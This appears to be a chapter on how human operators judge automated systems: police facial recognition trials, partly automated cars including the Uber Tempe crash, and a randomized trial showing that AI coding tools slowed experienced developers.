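Operators in the same trial could see very different results. During one Welsh operation, an operator got no correct alerts in his van, while colleagues elsewhere in the city centre found and arrested several people. He grew frustrated and came to trust the alerts less. His distrust may have been sensible if the van's camera was badly placed, but a few hours in one van gave him little evidence about the system as a whole.

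In London, operators judged all five alerts credible on the first two days that the researchers observed. Over the last four days they judged 22 of 38 credible. The daily figures were 3 of 5, 3 of 9, 7 of 9 and 9 of 15. Wrong alerts may have made the operators more careful, but the share they accepted did not fall steadily. The watchlists had also grown from fewer than 500 people to about 2,000 or more, so the later alerts may have been less convincing.

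Boredom could affect operators in opposite ways. At the 2017 Champions League football final in Cardiff, operators became bored and frustrated by a stream of false alerts with low scores. Someone in that position may start dismissing alerts without looking closely. In London, operators often watched the screens for hours while almost nothing happened, so an alert was suddenly exciting. Fussey and colleagues suggest that this made operators more willing to accept the rare alert.

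One incident in Stratford fits this suggestion. Late in the afternoon, after a day without activity, the system matched a woman to a watchlist entry for serious firearms offences. Officers rushed to find her, but they had been standing so close to the camera that she had already disappeared into the shopping centre. When they caught up with her, they found she was not the person on the watchlist. The long wait may have made them eager, but so might the seriousness of the offence, and they had little time to think. To isolate the effect of boredom, researchers would need to show operators the same alerts after quiet and busy periods.

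Lack of time clearly mattered in Leicester Square in December 2018. An officer's radio and tablet both failed, so he left the van and chased a man on foot after having almost no time to compare the pictures. The person in the watchlist photograph had moles that the man did not have, and eyes of a different colour.

When London officers disagreed about whether to stop someone, they always ended up trying to, which was not the case in South Wales. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes a "presumption to intervene". Because of this presumption, a stop did not always mean that everyone in the van believed the alert.

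### How often the London officers were right

The two publications on the London trial give slightly different totals for the same six operations. The article does not explain the difference, which is too small to affect the overall findings.

| | Fussey and Murray | Sum of the daily figures in Fussey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 42 | 43 |
| Judged credible by operators | 26 | 27 |
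| Confirmed correct after an identity check | 8 | 9 |

According to the report, the software produced 46 alerts, of which 42 were eligible for analysis. Officers tried to stop 26 people, but lost four of them in the crowd. They checked the identity of the other 22 and found that the software had misidentified 14 and correctly identified eight.

The police confirmed 8 of the 42 alerts as correct (19%), which was 36% of the 22 people they managed to check. The software's true precision could be higher than either figure, because nobody established the identity of the four people lost in the crowd or the 16 whom operators rejected. If the software had been right about all 20, its precision would have been 67% (28 of 42). That is very unlikely, since operators had presumably rejected the least convincing alerts, but it shows how much the measured accuracy depended on their judgment.

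The operators' check seems to have helped, though not enough to make an alert reliable. If all 16 rejections were correct, the check spared 16 people an unnecessary stop, but nearly two-thirds of the people officers then questioned were also the wrong people. The task is hard because the software selects strangers who resemble someone on the list. Officers may also have judged an alert "credible" when they thought it worth a question, even if they doubted that it was right. The 26 attempted stops therefore do not show that officers overestimated the system in 26 cases.

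A correct face match could still mislead officers about why someone was wanted if the information beside the photograph was out of date. Fussey and Murray found that the system sometimes flagged people for a serious offence that the courts had already dealt with. Officers then arrested them for a lesser offence that would probably not have put them on the watchlist.

### Why the Welsh totals are hard to interpret

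At the Champions League final, the South Wales system issued 2,632 alerts over four days, and operators judged 78 of them (3%) credible. Across all later events in the trial, it issued 268 alerts, and operators judged 80 (30%) credible. The combined rate of 5% (158 of 2,900 alerts) is therefore not representative of either the final or the later events.

The police changed several things between these events. For the final, they had collected photographs from British, Spanish, Italian and other European forces, many of poor quality. Some came from surveillance operations and showed people smiling, squinting or tilting their heads. Afterwards, the force started a programme to improve its custody photographs. It also upgraded the algorithm midway through the trial, which Fussey and colleagues say significantly improved accuracy. By the Six Nations rugby matches of early 2018, it had raised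 the threshold from the supplier's recommended 0.55 to 0.59.

The higher threshold would have made wrong alerts rarer without making the software better at recognising faces. As with the hospital-style alerts discussed earlier, it probably also meant that the software missed more wanted people, and the operators could not see these misses.

The upgrade complicates the comparison further, because a new version can fail on faces that the old one recognised, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall. Readers cannot tell from the published totals how much each change contributed. The police could have separated the effects by saving the video from one event and running both versions on it at both thresholds.

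The operators may have changed too. In the Welsh figures, "credible" means that an operator believed the alert, not that an identity check confirmed it, so a rising share of credible alerts could reflect better software, more trusting operators or both. An operator who had learned at the football final to dismiss nearly every alert would have been badly prepared for the Six Nations matches, where operators judged 22 of 48 alerts credible.

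Even the basic alert counts varied between sources. Police figures reported by Fortune (2018) gave ten correct alerts and seven wrong ones for an Elvis festival in September 2017, while the researchers' table lists 18 alerts, 11 of them judged credible. Fussey and colleagues attribute such differences to problems with the operators' logbooks, which the force later redesigned. Most events produced so few alerts that one or two recording errors could noticeably change the percentages.

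### How the police now define accuracy

The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the official guidance for forces in England and Wales, bases accuracy on two measures. One is the true recognition rate, the police term for sensitivity. It measures how often the system correctly issues an alert when someone on the watchlist passes through the camera's zone.

The false alert rate is the number of people not on the watchlist who trigger an alert, divided by the number of people who pass the camera. One false alert per 1,000 people gives a rate of 0.1%. The divisor should exclude people on the watchlist, but so few of them are in a crowd that including them makes almost no difference.

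The guidance also distinguishes between what an operator concludes from the pictures and what officers learn by speaking to the person. An alert is false if the operator decides that the faces differ, and "confirmed false" if officers speak to the person and establish that the software was wrong. The guidance makes the same distinction for true alerts.

The College gives no term for precision, the share of alerts that are correct. Officers need to know the precision when an alert appears, because it indicates how likely they are to be stopping the wrong person. Two trials in 2026 show how much this omission matters.

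British Transport Police, which polices the railways, began a pilot at London stations on 11 February 2026. In June, Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reported that the system had scanned more than 330,000 faces and issued one alert, which was wrong. Big Brother Watch campaigns against such surveillance, but Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* also reported only that one wrong alert by the end of July, after the force had scanned more than 500,000 faces in 18 operations.

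The Met tested cameras fixed to lampposts and other street furniture in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests and one false alert among more than 470,000 people. It does not give the total number of alerts, but the force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the number for each operation. The table uses the 12 entries in that record for North End, Croydon's main shopping street, from January to March. The record does not mark which operations used the fixed cameras, so these entries may not exactly match the second half of the pilot.

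| | London stations, February to July 2026 | North End, Croydon, January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | more than 500,000 | about 262,000 |
| Alerts | 1 | 161 |
| Confirmed correct | 0 | 157 |
| Thought correct but not confirmed | 0 | 3 |
| Confirmed wrong | 1 | 1 |
| False alert rate | about 0.0002% | about 0.0004% |
| Precision | 0% | at least 97.5% |

The station system had a slightly lower official false alert rate than the Croydon system, but the difference is meaningless because each produced only one wrong alert. Officers' experiences did differ, though. A Croydon officer who got an alert could be almost certain it was right, whereas the only alert at the stations identified the wrong person.

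The station pilot's precision of 0% is weak evidence against the software because it rests on a single alert. Even if nine alerts in ten were right, the first would be wrong one time in ten. The stronger criticism is that the pilot scanned half a million faces without finding anyone on its list.

### What a small percentage leaves out

A low false alert rate can still produce many wrong alerts in a large crowd. At the 0.1% rate in the College's example, a system that scanned 500,000 people would wrongly flag 500. The Home Office set the same rate as its target for an immigration trial at the Welsh port of Holyhead in November 2025. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition* reports that the system scanned about 7,500 faces, with two interventions, one arrest and no wrong alerts. The target would have allowed seven wrong alerts, more than the number of people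 the police had reason to stop.

British Transport Police gives a more confusing figure in its answers to common questions, saying that in the Met's experience about one in 230,000 "recognitions" was incorrect. Many readers would take "recognitions" to mean alerts, but about one in 208 of the Met's alerts was false in the year to September 2025. Police Professional's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* gives ten false alerts out of 2,077, issued in 203 operations.

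The force's figure makes sense only if "recognitions" means faces scanned. The Met reported a false alert rate of 0.0003%, or about one in 300,000, for more than three million faces that year, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. A new engagement officer who took "recognitions" to mean alerts would start work believing that alerts were almost never wrong.

Claims about bias also depend on the choice of denominator. Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether chance could explain the imbalance depends on who walked past the cameras. If half of them were black and the system was equally likely to be wrong about anyone, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve black people about one time in 18. If a fifth of them were black,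 this would happen less than once in 10,000 times. The force is right that ten cases are too few to measure the size of any bias, but they can still be strong evidence that one exists.

The Met also says that nobody has been arrested because of a false alert. This leaves out people whom officers stopped and then let go. An officer may remember a false alert as a brief conversation that ended well, but Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom police detained and released in 2024 after the system misidentified him, described the technology as "stop and search on steroids". He and Big Brother Watch challenged the Met in court. The High Court ruled in April 2026 that the force had not breached human rights or privacy law, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*.

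### Whether officers still catch wrong alerts

The Metropolitan Police's recent figures show little evidence that officers' checks work as a safeguard against wrong alerts, though police forces cite them as one. In the observed London trials, operators rejected 16 of 42 alerts after looking at the pictures. The Metropolitan Police record from January to 7 September 2026 lists 13 false alerts, all "confirmed". If the force follows the College of Policing's definitions, officers spoke to the wrong person 13 times, and operators never rejected an alert from the pictures alone.

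Record-keeping may partly explain this. A few rows in the record are inconsistent, and operators may have dismissed some alerts without entering them. The software has also changed since 2019, and the Met's threshold has risen from 0.55 to 0.64. If the system now makes mistakes only when two people look very alike, the remaining errors will be the hardest for an officer to spot.

The officers' experience probably matters as well. An officer who has seen 150 correct alerts in a row has good reason to believe the next one and little practice in rejecting any. Her mental model may be accurate, since nearly all alerts are right, but it doesn't help her recognise the exceptions. The false alert in the Croydon pilot led to what the Metropolitan Police calls a "brief interaction", in which officers quickly realised the mistake by talking to the person. Comparing the pictures had not prevented the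 stop.

To measure what officers add by comparing the pictures, a force could mix mismatched pairs into a training session and count how many the officers reject. Hiding the system's scores from half the officers would also show whether a high score still sways their judgment.

### Finding the people whom the cameras miss

The police cannot calculate the true recognition rate from the arrests and wrong alerts in these results. They would also need to know how many people on the watchlist walked past the camera, and they usually don't know where those people are.

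British Transport Police keeps its CCTV footage for 31 days, so somebody could search it for people the software missed. But searching half a million faces by eye would take a huge amount of work, and the same software would probably miss the same faces.

Police can measure how often the system recognises people on a watchlist by including people whose movements they know. The College of Policing calls such a list a "Blue Watchlist". Police officers and staff add their own photographs to it and walk through the zone among the public. If 20 of them pass and 18 trigger an alert, the measured true recognition rate is 90%, although with so few people the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Having them pass several times, at busy and quiet periods, would give a better idea of when the system fails.

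Results from planted staff may still be too favourable, because staff can supply recent, well-lit photographs and have no reason to avoid the camera. A wanted person may have only an old custody photograph on file and may be looking down, wearing a hat or hiding in a group. Planted staff should therefore use photographs like those on the real watchlist and walk as they normally would.

Berlin police used watchlists of volunteers in their trial. Fussey and Murray found it unclear whether the Met had considered doing the same before deciding to test the technology during real police operations. Combining a test with an operation also made it harder to treat the public fairly. People have the right to decline to take part in research, but walking around the cameras to do so can look suspicious to a police officer.

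### Why the station pilot found nobody

Planted staff could help explain the result at the stations. If most of them triggered alerts, the listed offenders had probably not walked past. If few did, the cameras, lighting or software would be at fault. British Transport Police does not mention a true recognition rate in its replies to critics, so both explanations remain possible.

The force's main reply, quoted by Jaffer (2026) in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, is that it set "a deliberately high threshold to prioritise accuracy". Jaffer explains the high threshold in terms of which offenders the system is meant to find, and so who is on the list. The force seems instead to mean the similarity score, which sets how closely a face must match, since it adds that the setting reduces misidentification. Both readings are natural because the pilot also concentrates on serious offences.

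The size of the watchlists may explain the contrast with Croydon. The Met's usually contained about 17,000 people in early 2026, whereas the British Transport Police policy describes lists of several hundred to a few thousand. In another reply, the British Transport Police said it had begun with "a more limited watchlist" and expanded it in a controlled way. A high similarity threshold cannot explain the contrast, because both forces use a setting of 0.64 and software from the Japanese company NEC.

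The list's length alone probably doesn't explain the result, though. In Croydon, about one face in 1,670 produced a confirmed correct alert. At that rate, 500,000 faces at the stations would have produced about 300. If the station list had 1,000 names instead of 17,000, and each person on it was as likely to walk past as someone on the Met's list, the expected number would fall to about 18, and getting zero by chance would still be very unlikely.

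People on the Croydon list may therefore have been more likely to pass the cameras than people on the station list. Croydon's shopping street attracts local people, and 61% of the offences linked to arrests in the pilot had taken place in Croydon. A large station draws travellers from across the country, and someone who once committed an offence on a train may not return to that station for months. The station system could also have missed some people on its list who did pass. According to the force's policy, a busier area can cause more missed matches.

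Arrests that officers made without the software support the idea that the watchlist was too narrow. During the station operations, they arrested 13 people for offences such as theft and breaching court orders, and four people wanted by other forces. The pilot's watchlist covered only people of interest to British Transport Police, so someone wanted solely by another force could walk past the camera without raising an alert. Under the official definition, this would not count as a missed alert because the person was not on the list.

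The force properly excludes these arrests from its facial recognition figures. It also says that crime fell during the operations, but attributes the fall to wider police activity and the presence of more officers. The Met presents a 10.5% fall in crime in Croydon, compared with the same period a year earlier, as a sign of how powerful the technology is. But officers were also on the street whenever the Croydon cameras were on, so a comparison with the previous year cannot separate their effect from that of the software.

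Critics can also read too much into the station figures. Big Brother Watch's *Zero success despite extortionate facial recognition rollout* uses them to argue that "replacing officers with AI surveillance" does not make Londoners safer. But the force used the cameras alongside officers, and a count of correct alerts does not measure safety. The figures do support a narrower objection to the money and police time spent on the trial, which had reached more than £320,000 and nearly 100 hours by July.

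A second trial at Holyhead, in February 2026, was similarly hard to interpret. Over three days, immigration officials checked thousands of passengers from Dublin against a list of 6,535 people and found no matches, according to The Detail's *Dublin-Holyhead facial recognition trial scans thousands but finds no matches*. Perhaps nobody on the list made the crossing, or perhaps the cameras missed someone.

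British Transport Police extended its pilot to London Underground stations on 11 August 2026 and plans to continue until November, according to Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026). The force has changed its equipment, procedures, camera locations and watchlists during the pilot, so a single total would be as hard to interpret as the one from South Wales. On its page about the pilot, the force promises a full assessment when the work is complete, but there appears to have been none by early October 2026.

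## Drivers and test operators of partly automated cars

A partly automated car steers, brakes and controls its speed, but the person supervising it has to notice when it is about to make a mistake and take over, sometimes within two or three seconds. She may get no alert, so she needs some idea of what the car handles badly, and she has to keep watching through long stretches when it handles everything well. Owners of cars with Level 2 systems do this on their way to work, and companies developing self-driving cars pay test operators to do it.

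### Ten drivers over four weeks

*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) examined how drivers change as they get used to partial automation. The researchers lent a Volvo S90 to each of ten volunteers. The car had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the vehicle ahead, and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that adds steering to keep the car in its lane. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they operated electronics by hand, such as a phone or the car's console, or took both hands off the wheel.

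A later analysis, *Rinse and repeat* by Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), describes the trial in more detail. The volunteers lived around Boston and commuted five days a week, with at least 30 minutes of highway driving each way. Each had about 90 minutes of training, which covered the systems' limits and ended with a practice drive. They then used the car as they would their own and chose when to turn the automation on, while cameras recorded them. The table gives the analysis's figures for these ten drivers on highways. "Other tasks" includes eating, grooming and using electronics.

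| Share of driving time | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | No automation, weeks 1–2 | No automation, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other tasks that need eyes and hands | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| Handling a phone | 1.3% | 6.3% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Both hands off the wheel | 0.5% | 6.2% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

In the first two weeks, the drivers did fewer things besides driving when they used Pilot Assist than when they drove unassisted, perhaps because they were watching an unfamiliar system. This caution had gone by the last two weeks, when the odds that a driver using Pilot Assist had both hands off the wheel were 9.6 times as high as at the start, and 17.4 times as high as in unassisted driving during the same weeks.

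The direction of the change is more believable than its size. The ten drivers together used Pilot Assist for about 1.6 hours of the analysed driving in the first half of the trial and 1.0 hour in the second. The 6.2% in the second half is therefore less than four minutes, and one or two drivers could account for most of it. The 95% confidence interval for the 17.4 is 3.4 to 88.

Published numbers for this trial differ. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) originally described 20 drivers of two car models. The institute later found errors in its coding of the Volvo video, corrected those results and dropped the other car. According to its correction, drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the beginning. That figure seems to come from the comparison with unassisted driving, since the figure for the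 change over time is 9.6 in the later analysis.

The cameras recorded what drivers did, not what they expected from the car. Reagan suggested that some "may be getting lulled into a false sense of security". A driver with her hands in her lap may believe that the car can handle any bend. Or she may have learned, correctly, that it keeps its lane on a straight, quiet highway, and be ready to take the wheel at the next exit. Asking drivers to predict where the automated steering would cut out would have helped to distinguish these two beliefs.

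### When the careful weeks are missing

The researchers ran the trial again with 19 more drivers. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) compares all three groups. Volvo dealers updated the cars' software between the groups, though the researchers hadn't asked them to. After an update in June 2017, the steering stayed on in places where it used to cut out, such as curves and tunnels, and one in July 2018 made the warnings to hold the wheel more urgent.

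Ten people drove the cars between the two updates. They almost never took both hands off the wheel, but the share of Pilot Assist time they spent on other tasks rose from 7.4% to 24.7%, mostly because of activities like eating and grooming. Without Pilot Assist, the share fell from 12.8% to 9.6%. In a two-week trial, both this group and the original ten would have appeared less distracted with the system on, but over the next two weeks they were more distracted with it on.

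The nine people who drove after both updates had no careful period. They spent 31.8% of their Pilot Assist time on other tasks in the first two weeks and 33.7% in the last two, about twice as much as when driving unassisted. Their training had emphasised the benefits of the automation instead of its limits, much like the upbeat training in the AAA Foundation's experiment on names. They also had newer software and drove more than twice as many highway hours as either of the other groups. Reagan and colleagues suggest that so much time on roads where the system performs well may have made drivers relax sooner. The study was not designed in a way that would let researchers separate the effects of training, software and highway driving.

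A warning to hold the wheel may not solve the problem, because a driver can learn how long the system lets her ignore it (IIHS, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*). Someone who touches the wheel at each reminder and then goes back to her phone has an accurate mental model of the reminder, but that doesn't help her see a stopped lorry. This is a good reason to track drivers' eyes or head position, as Reagan and colleagues recommend, and not only their hands.

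### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes with one operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

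Uber's software used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It sorted each object it detected into a class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and predicted the object's path from its class and its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It could therefore treat a person halfway across the road as a new, stationary object.

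| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
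| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | Operator takes the wheel |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the developers had made no provision for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The software assigned no destination to pedestrians there, so it could have predicted her crossing only from her movement, and only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian while it tracked her.

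The one-second delay was deliberate. If avoiding a collision seemed to require very hard braking, the software delayed braking for a second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms could have made the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The car covered about 60 feet in that second. The software then braked hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, even though hard braking would have softened the impact.

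Volvo's emergency braking might have helped, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

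To reduce false alarms, Uber had thus accepted a system that could miss a real hazard, and it relied on the operator to catch what the system missed. But the software gave her no warning when the delay began. A warning then would have come 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for a full stop, which took about 2.1 seconds of hard braking. She could have prevented the collision only by noticing the woman before the software recognised the danger.

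### What the operator did, and what she had been told

The operator was watching her phone. The phone's records show that her account streamed a television show throughout the trip, and a camera in the car recorded her looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her last look began about six seconds before the crash and lasted about five. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and begin to respond in time. It names the operator's distraction as the probable cause and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight among the contributing factors.

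Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Then a tablet made the note-taking simpler, and Uber gave both jobs to one person, which also let it run more cars. The operator now had to look away from the road at times to use the tablet, and nobody beside her would notice if she looked at something else. She had begun her training as the note-taker and switched to working alone on 25 October.

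Uber's supervisors had their own untested idea of how the operators behaved. They could check videos from inside the cars but rarely did unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. This is selective feedback again, because an operator whom nobody reported would look attentive. Nobody had reported the operator in the Tempe crash, and she had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

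The engineers must have known about the delay, since they had designed it. It is less clear what the operators knew.

| Fact | What the NTSB reports about telling operators |
|---|---|
| People cross away from crosswalks | Uber trained operators for this, partly with motorised dummies |
| The operator has to take over in an emergency | Uber's procedures required it |
| The software made no provision for such crossings | Training covered the system's limitations, but the report does not list them |
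| The software held back hard braking for a second, without an alert | Not stated |
| Volvo's emergency braking was off | Not stated |

Uber's trainers treated people crossing outside crosswalks as an ordinary hazard, but its software was not designed to account for them. Operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians routinely. If the car had usually passed them without incident, perhaps because they were out of its path, the operators could easily have concluded that the software could handle them.

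Uber also expected operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something. An operator who saw someone in the road therefore had some reason to wait to see if the car would slow down. If she had known about the delay, she would have had a stronger reason to intervene immediately.

The NTSB concluded that the operator's knowledge of the system was not a factor, because she had completed the training and understood how the system worked. It did not report what she expected the car to do if somebody crossed in front of it. She may have believed that it would brake, known that it might not but thought an emergency too unlikely to worry about, or been bored and given the matter no thought. Better information would help in the first case, but in the other two a person or a device would need to check that the operator is watching.

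Her account does not settle the question. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records show no interaction. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, or watching a system too little because it seldom fails. That is plausible, but she started the show before the drive began, so she might have done the same on her first day alone. Comparing videos of her early and later trips would have better tested whether experience had made her less careful.

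### Why a clean record lowers vigilance

The NTSB cites studies of air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants which found that people are poor at monitoring automation, and that they are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. Some of the police operators watching for face matches also got bored during long waits.

Drivers can also learn from uneventful glances away that it is safe to look away. On her first lap of the route, about 23 minutes before the crash, the Tempe operator looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch where the crash later happened, and nothing went wrong. A driver who concludes that she can safely look away is right nearly every time, but her experience gives her little information about the rare time when it is dangerous.

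How little can be worked out. Suppose that each trip has the same chance p of a dangerous failure and that trips are independent. The chance of n trips without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure chance that is still compatible with such a record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n when n is large.

The Tempe operator had completed the test route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB does not say how many of those trips went smoothly, but suppose that none included a failure that would have hurt someone. Her record would still be compatible with a failure chance of up to about 3 ÷ 73, or 4% per trip. That is one trip in 24, which would be far too high for a car on a public road. The true chance could be much lower, but 73 trips are too few to show that.

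Now suppose the true chance of a dangerous failure were one in 1,000 on each trip. An operator who made 73 trips would have a 93% chance of never seeing one. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe. If each made 73 trips, about 236 of them would never see a dangerous failure, but the whole group would have about 19. Most operators would truthfully report that they had never seen the car fail dangerously, so a company that wanted to know the risk would have to pool their records instead of asking for their impressions.

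Pooling also has limits. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times by the time of the crash, but daylight trips provide little evidence of how a car will respond to a person with a bicycle crossing in the dark, and trips with old software may provide little evidence about the current version. A supervised trip can also end without a crash because the operator prevented one, so the calculation works only if the company counts those interventions as failures.

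When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. The alerts don't depend on the operator believing a failure is likely.

### Supervised cars and robotaxis in 2025 and 2026

The recent evidence consists mostly of crash counts, which show little about how well anyone was watching. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, from the critical newsletter Motorhead (2026), says that crashes with Tesla's supervised driving system have risen faster than the miles driven, and emphasises a shift towards city streets. But by its own figures, city streets account for about 42% of the miles and 44% of the crashes in which airbags deployed, so the shift explains little of the rise. More use by inattentive drivers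 and changes in the software could each explain part of it, but the crash totals cannot separate the two effects.

Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, at first carried safety monitors, whose job was like the Tempe operator's. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, reports nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025. That is about one per 55,000 miles, compared with one per 200,000 for human drivers, including an estimate of crashes not reported to the police. With only nine crashes, the robotaxis' underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 29,000 miles to one per 122,000. Chance alone therefore doesn't explain the gap, but different rules for counting minor bumps might. Tesla had also redacted much of the detail, so it is hard to tell who was at fault.

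These figures measure the car and its monitor together. The software would have been worse than the count suggests if monitors prevented many other crashes, but monitors may also have partly caused some of the nine by intervening too late or in a way that increased the danger. Judging the software would require knowing how often the monitors stepped in and what would have happened if they had not.

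Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes that happened while a remote operator, rather than the software, was driving. In July 2025, a monitor asked for help, and the remote operator sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator drove into a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Engadget reports that the monitors sat behind the wheel, but Jacobs puts Austin's monitors in the front passenger seat, where taking over would be harder. Neither reports how closely the monitors were watching or what Tesla had told them about the software's weaknesses, so the questions about the Tempe operator's beliefs remain open for these monitors too.

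Tesla has since begun to run cars without monitors. TechRadar's *Tesla's Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* reports that the company claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". If each mile counts as a separate trial, that claim would still be compatible with a rate of up to about one notable incident per 127,000 miles. The claim also depends on whether Tesla considers hitting a bollard notable. In November 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reported eight crashes in the company's fully autonomous Cybercab service, which was then two months old. Without the mileage and the causes of the crashes, that number cannot show whether the cars do better or worse than those that carried a monitor.

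## Trials of AI coding tools and software agents

In a 2025 trial of AI coding tools, each task was randomly assigned to either allow or forbid the use of AI, so that the time taken could be compared fairly. The programmers expected the tools to save them time and still believed afterwards that they had, but on average tasks took longer when AI was allowed.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports a trial that Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The 16 participants were regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old and averaged more than a million lines of code.

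Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After collecting the forecasts, the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. If they allowed it, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and versions of Anthropic's Claude that were among the best models available between February and June 2025. Another developer typically reviewed the finished code. The original developer then made any needed changes and reported the total time.

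Fixing the tasks in advance made the result harder to distort. A developer with AI may write longer code or split one change into several, which looks like more output even if no more work gets done. The researchers instead measured how long people took to finish a task that they had already described:

effect of AI = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Across 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed, tasks took an estimated 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw average times differed by 34%, but the researchers adjusted for the tasks with AI being slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. The table applies the forecasts and the result to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

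| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

### Why the developers did not notice

The developers understood their own work well enough to generally predict which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they misjudged how the tool affected those times, which they could not observe directly because they did each task only once.

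A developer would have learned little from comparing their own tasks done with AI to those done without it. On average, each did eight or nine tasks with AI and seven without, and the work ranged from minutes to hours, so a 19% difference could easily go unnoticed. The researchers could detect it because they pooled everyone's records and adjusted for difficulty. With so little evidence of their own, the developers may have relied on their expectations, and their estimate of the time saved fell only from 24% to 20%.

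Working with AI may also have felt quicker than it was. Screen recordings of 74 tasks show that, when developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share instructing the AI, waiting for it, checking its output or doing nothing visible. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. Someone who judges time by effort could easily underestimate how long they spent working with AI.

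AI seemed to help with some tasks, and developers may have remembered these more easily. One developer thought it had saved three hours on a feature of the version-control program Git that was new to them. Another lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded its attempts and solved the problem without it. The slowdown was greater on tasks that developers already knew well, so a mental model that distinguished familiar from unfamiliar tasks would have been more useful to them than an accurate estimate of AI's average effect on their speed.

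Optimism about AI may have helped cause the slowdown as well as hide it, because developers who noticed that AI slowed them down were free to stop using it. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible factors and found some evidence that five contributed: over-optimism, the developers' familiarity with their code, the size and complexity of the projects, unreliable suggestions (developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's), and knowledge that nobody had written down. For example, a developer may know that an odd-looking line has to stay because old data depend on it, but that information is not available to the AI. The researchers warn that the data are too limited to establish the effect of any single factor.

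After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. This was not necessarily a mistake, because some may have preferred easier work even if it took longer.

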